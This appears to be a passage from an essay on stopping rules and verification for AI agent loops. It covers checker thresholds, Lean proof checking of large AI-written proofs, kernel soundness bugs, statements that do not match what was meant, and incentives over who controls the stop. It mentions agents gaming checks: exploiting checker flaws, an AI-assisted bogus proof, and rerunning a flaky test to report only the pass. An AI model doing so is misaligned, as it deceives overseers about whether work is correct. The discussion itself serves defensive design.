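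The best thresholds depend on the expected loss from each option. Suppose the score *q* is the true probability that the work is correct. Accepting the work without a strong check loses (1 − *q*)(*V* + *h*) on average, rejecting it loses *q*(1 − *V*), and running the check loses *k*. The best option is the one with the smallest loss. With *h* = 1 and *k* = 0.1, a single attempt needs the strong check when *q* is between 10% and 90%. In a loop with *V* = 0.53, that range moves up to 21–93%, because rejected work is easier to replace and a false success does more damage.

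Real scores are rarely such accurate probabilities, so Kiyani and colleagues designed an algorithm that adjusts the thresholds after strong checks. The user chooses what share of wrong answers the weak checker may accept on its own, say 5%. When a strong check reveals a wrong answer, the algorithm raises the upper threshold if the answer scored above it and lowers it if the answer scored below. The average rise is 19 times the average fall, so the threshold settles where about 5% of wrong answers score above it. The algorithm adjusts the lower threshold similarly to limit how many correct answers the weak checker rejects.

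The algorithm also sends a small random sample of the high- and low-scoring answers to the strong checker. Otherwise, a lenient weaker checker could accept almost everything without anyone noticing its mistakes. The login suite gives a top score to any patch that passes its three tests, so only a random check by the strong checker would expose the flaw with expired sessions.

Kiyani and colleagues tested the method on small Sudoku puzzles, where a model proposes one digit at a time and a single wrong digit often makes the puzzle unsolvable.

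| Policy | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap checker only | 33.6% | 0 |
| Error limits of 30% | 34.5% | 0.68 |
| Error limits of 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Error limits of 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Strong check every time | 44.2% | 5.32 |

With error limits of 1%, the method used 46% fewer strong checks than checking every time and solved almost as many puzzles. It saved less on the hardest mathematics problems, where it got 60% right with 2 strong checks per problem, versus 63.5% with 2.8 checks. The weaker checker's scores were less decisive on those problems, so skipping strong checks reduced accuracy more.

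The error limits apply to averages over all tasks. A rule can meet a 5% limit overall and still accept most wrong answers of one rare kind, so a developer with several types of task may want a separate limit for each type.

### Proof checkers and very long loops

A proof checker has the *f* closest to zero of all the checkers discussed here. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs. Its core program, the kernel, checks every logical step.

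When *f* is 0, the value of an unlimited loop simplifies to

*V* = 1 − *c*/(*pt*)

so continuing pays whenever an attempt costs less than its chance of producing an accepted proof. Suppose an agent's attempts at a theorem succeed once in a thousand tries. With the running example's checker, only 0.9% of accepted proofs would be correct. If the checker accepted just one wrong proof in a million and everything else stayed the same, 99.9% would be.

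Large proofs need an even more reliable checker because their parts depend on each other. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, using about 13 million lines of Lean and six billion output tokens. The proof contains 29,511 intermediate theorems. If each had an independent one-in-100,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be 26%.

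The agents also had to avoid trying to prove false statements, so other agents usually reviewed a statement before anyone worked on a proof. One false lemma passed a review, but another agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first reviewer had only argued about. These reviews mainly kept agents from stopping too late, since Lean would have rejected any proof of the false lemma.

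### Rechecking the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the platform coordinating the agents marked the theorem "Proved" late on the eleventh day. The platform had checked each intermediate theorem separately, assuming that the theorems it relied on were true. The paper quotes an agent telling the team to call the theorem proved only "pending the independent re-check".

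The next morning, the team recompiled every theorem outside the platform. A day later, they built the whole proof as a single project, with a setting that makes the build fail if the proof has a gap or relies on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. A clean build takes almost six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores, which is short compared with the 11 days of work it checks.

The team then ran two outside programs. One, comparator, confirmed that the theorem matched a reference statement and replayed the proof through Lean's kernel. The other, nanoda, is a separate version of the kernel written in a different programming language, so it is less likely to have the same bugs.

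That protection matters because the kernel can be wrong. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) describes a bug that let a malicious program get any statement accepted, even when the user ran comparator. skybrian's forum post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers' account of an invalid, AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that exploited the bug. The developers released a fix an hour after someone reported the bug. Nanoda didn't have this bug, but it had a different one, and a single false proof could exploit both.

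A user can expose some tricks that fool a proof checker by listing the axioms a proof relies on. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a bogus proof, only a few lines long, that Lean displayed as checked, but its list of axioms included one that Lean doesn't normally need. An agent that searches for ways to pass the checker may find more such flaws, so a checker's *f* could be much higher for that agent's proofs than for proofs with ordinary mistakes.

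### Proving the right statement

Even a perfect proof checker can't verify that a formal statement matches what people meant. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but nobody can prove it.

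Making a statement too weak is a more dangerous mistake than making it false, because people eventually notice a false statement when every proof fails. If someone accidentally restricted Fermat's theorem to even exponents, Lean would accept a correct proof of the restricted statement, and a reader who saw only the title would think the whole theorem was proved.

A similar false success can occur when a paper comes with Lean code for only part of its results. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 290 of them came with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main result in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, so the false success occurs only if a reader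 assumes that Lean has checked the main result because the paper comes with Lean code.

Some statements are also much harder to check than Fermat's. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Axiom staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. According to the Xena post, the final statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library of Lean code. As of November 2026, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the library's definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the proof exists, since a wrong definition would probably have made the statement unprovable.

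The corresponding check was much easier for the Fermat proof because the goal is one line long, and the team also derived from it the version of the statement in Mathlib, Lean's community library. People who want to rely on a formal proof should therefore check the statement and definitions themselves and let the proof checker verify the proof.

### Reopening finished work

Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the classification of finite simple groups was complete, but others later found gaps, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026). A 1,221-page proof filled an important gap in 2004. Axiom's agents then found 34 more significant problems in the published work. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues used a different argument in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized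 in Lean*.

The first claim of completion was premature, but mathematicians could continue from the existing papers once they noticed the gaps. By contrast, researchers who stop a clinical trial early may permanently lose the control group. Reopening the work recovers some of the value lost by stopping, but it can't undo harm already done.

Suppose someone in the running example finds half of all false successes at no cost, and the agent then resumes with the same prospects as before. The earlier they find the mistakes, the less a false success costs on average.

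| When someone finds the mistake | Harm already done | Average cost of a false success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before delivery | 0 | 0.85 |
| During a release to a tenth of users | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| Later, after full release | 0.5 | 1.07 |
| Never | 1 | 1.53 |

A staged release is almost as good as a check before delivery if both are equally likely to reveal the mistake. It can also reveal bugs that appear only under real traffic, but a small release can miss rare ones. If a bug affects one login in 10,000, it takes about 30,000 logins to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Reaching that number takes ten times as long with a tenth of the users as with all of them.

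The agent also needs a better check when it resumes, or it may stop again without fixing the mistake. When a user resumes a Claude Code session, the tool restores an unfinished goal but not one it has marked as achieved, so a user who finds the bug with expired sessions would have to set the goal again. If she only repeats the old condition, the evaluator can accept the same three passing tests, so she should add a test for expired sessions first.

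### Who controls the stop

Drug approval shows why the party that benefits from a "yes" shouldn't always decide when to stop. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a company that pays for research and a regulator that decides whether to approve the drug. Both see every result. The company gains from any approval, while the regulator gains only if the drug is good and loses if it is bad. The company can abandon the research at any time.

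In the first version of the game, the company decides when to apply, and the regulator must approve or reject the drug on the evidence available. The company stops its research as soon as the evidence is just strong enough for approval. If a good drug is worth 1 to the regulator and a bad one −1, the company stops when the drug has a 50% chance of being good, the same threshold as in a single-shot task.

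Suppose the drug has a 30% chance of being good at the start, and research is free and causes no delay. The company then gets approval 60% of the time, and half of the approved drugs are bad. Every good drug gets approved, because the company keeps researching until the regulator would approve or the evidence shows that the drug is bad.

In the second version, the regulator can ask for more research. It demands stronger evidence, partly because it doesn't pay for the research. But approval is then harder to get, so the company gives up sooner when early results are poor.

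In the third version, the regulator commits to a standard before the research begins. It does best with a standard somewhat lower than the one it would demand in the second version, because the company is then willing to keep going after disappointing results. Both sides do at least as well as they would without the commitment. If research is free and delay does no harm, they learn the truth and make no mistakes.

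Henry and Ottaviani compare these outcomes with what a single planner would choose after weighing the costs and benefits to both sides. When research is expensive enough or delay harmful enough, giving the company control can be better for society than letting the regulator set the standard. The regulator ignores the company's costs and benefits, so it may demand too much evidence and lead the company to abandon good drugs. A strict independent judge can therefore cause false failures as well as prevent false successes.

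A contractor that earns a fee for each task its agent completes has a reason to stop at the first acceptable result, much like the drug company. If it charges for each attempt instead, it has a reason to continue too long. A user who pays for the attempts and bears the consequences of mistakes is closer to the planner, so she is better placed to set the stopping rule. Agreeing on the tests before the work starts, as Anthropic's generator and evaluator do, resembles the regulator's advance commitment.

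The model treats approval as irreversible. *Regulation with Experimentation* (2022), by Henry, Marco Loseto and Ottaviani, extends the question to later withdrawal and liability.

The company in the original model also can't hide unfavourable results. Henry and Ottaviani note that the outcome would be the same if the company saw the results privately and could prove them to the regulator, but only if the regulator also knew how long the research had lasted. An agent's evaluator likewise needs the full history of attempts. If an unreliable test passes once in twenty runs, an agent can repeat it until it passes and show only that result. The evaluator then can't know about the earlier failures.
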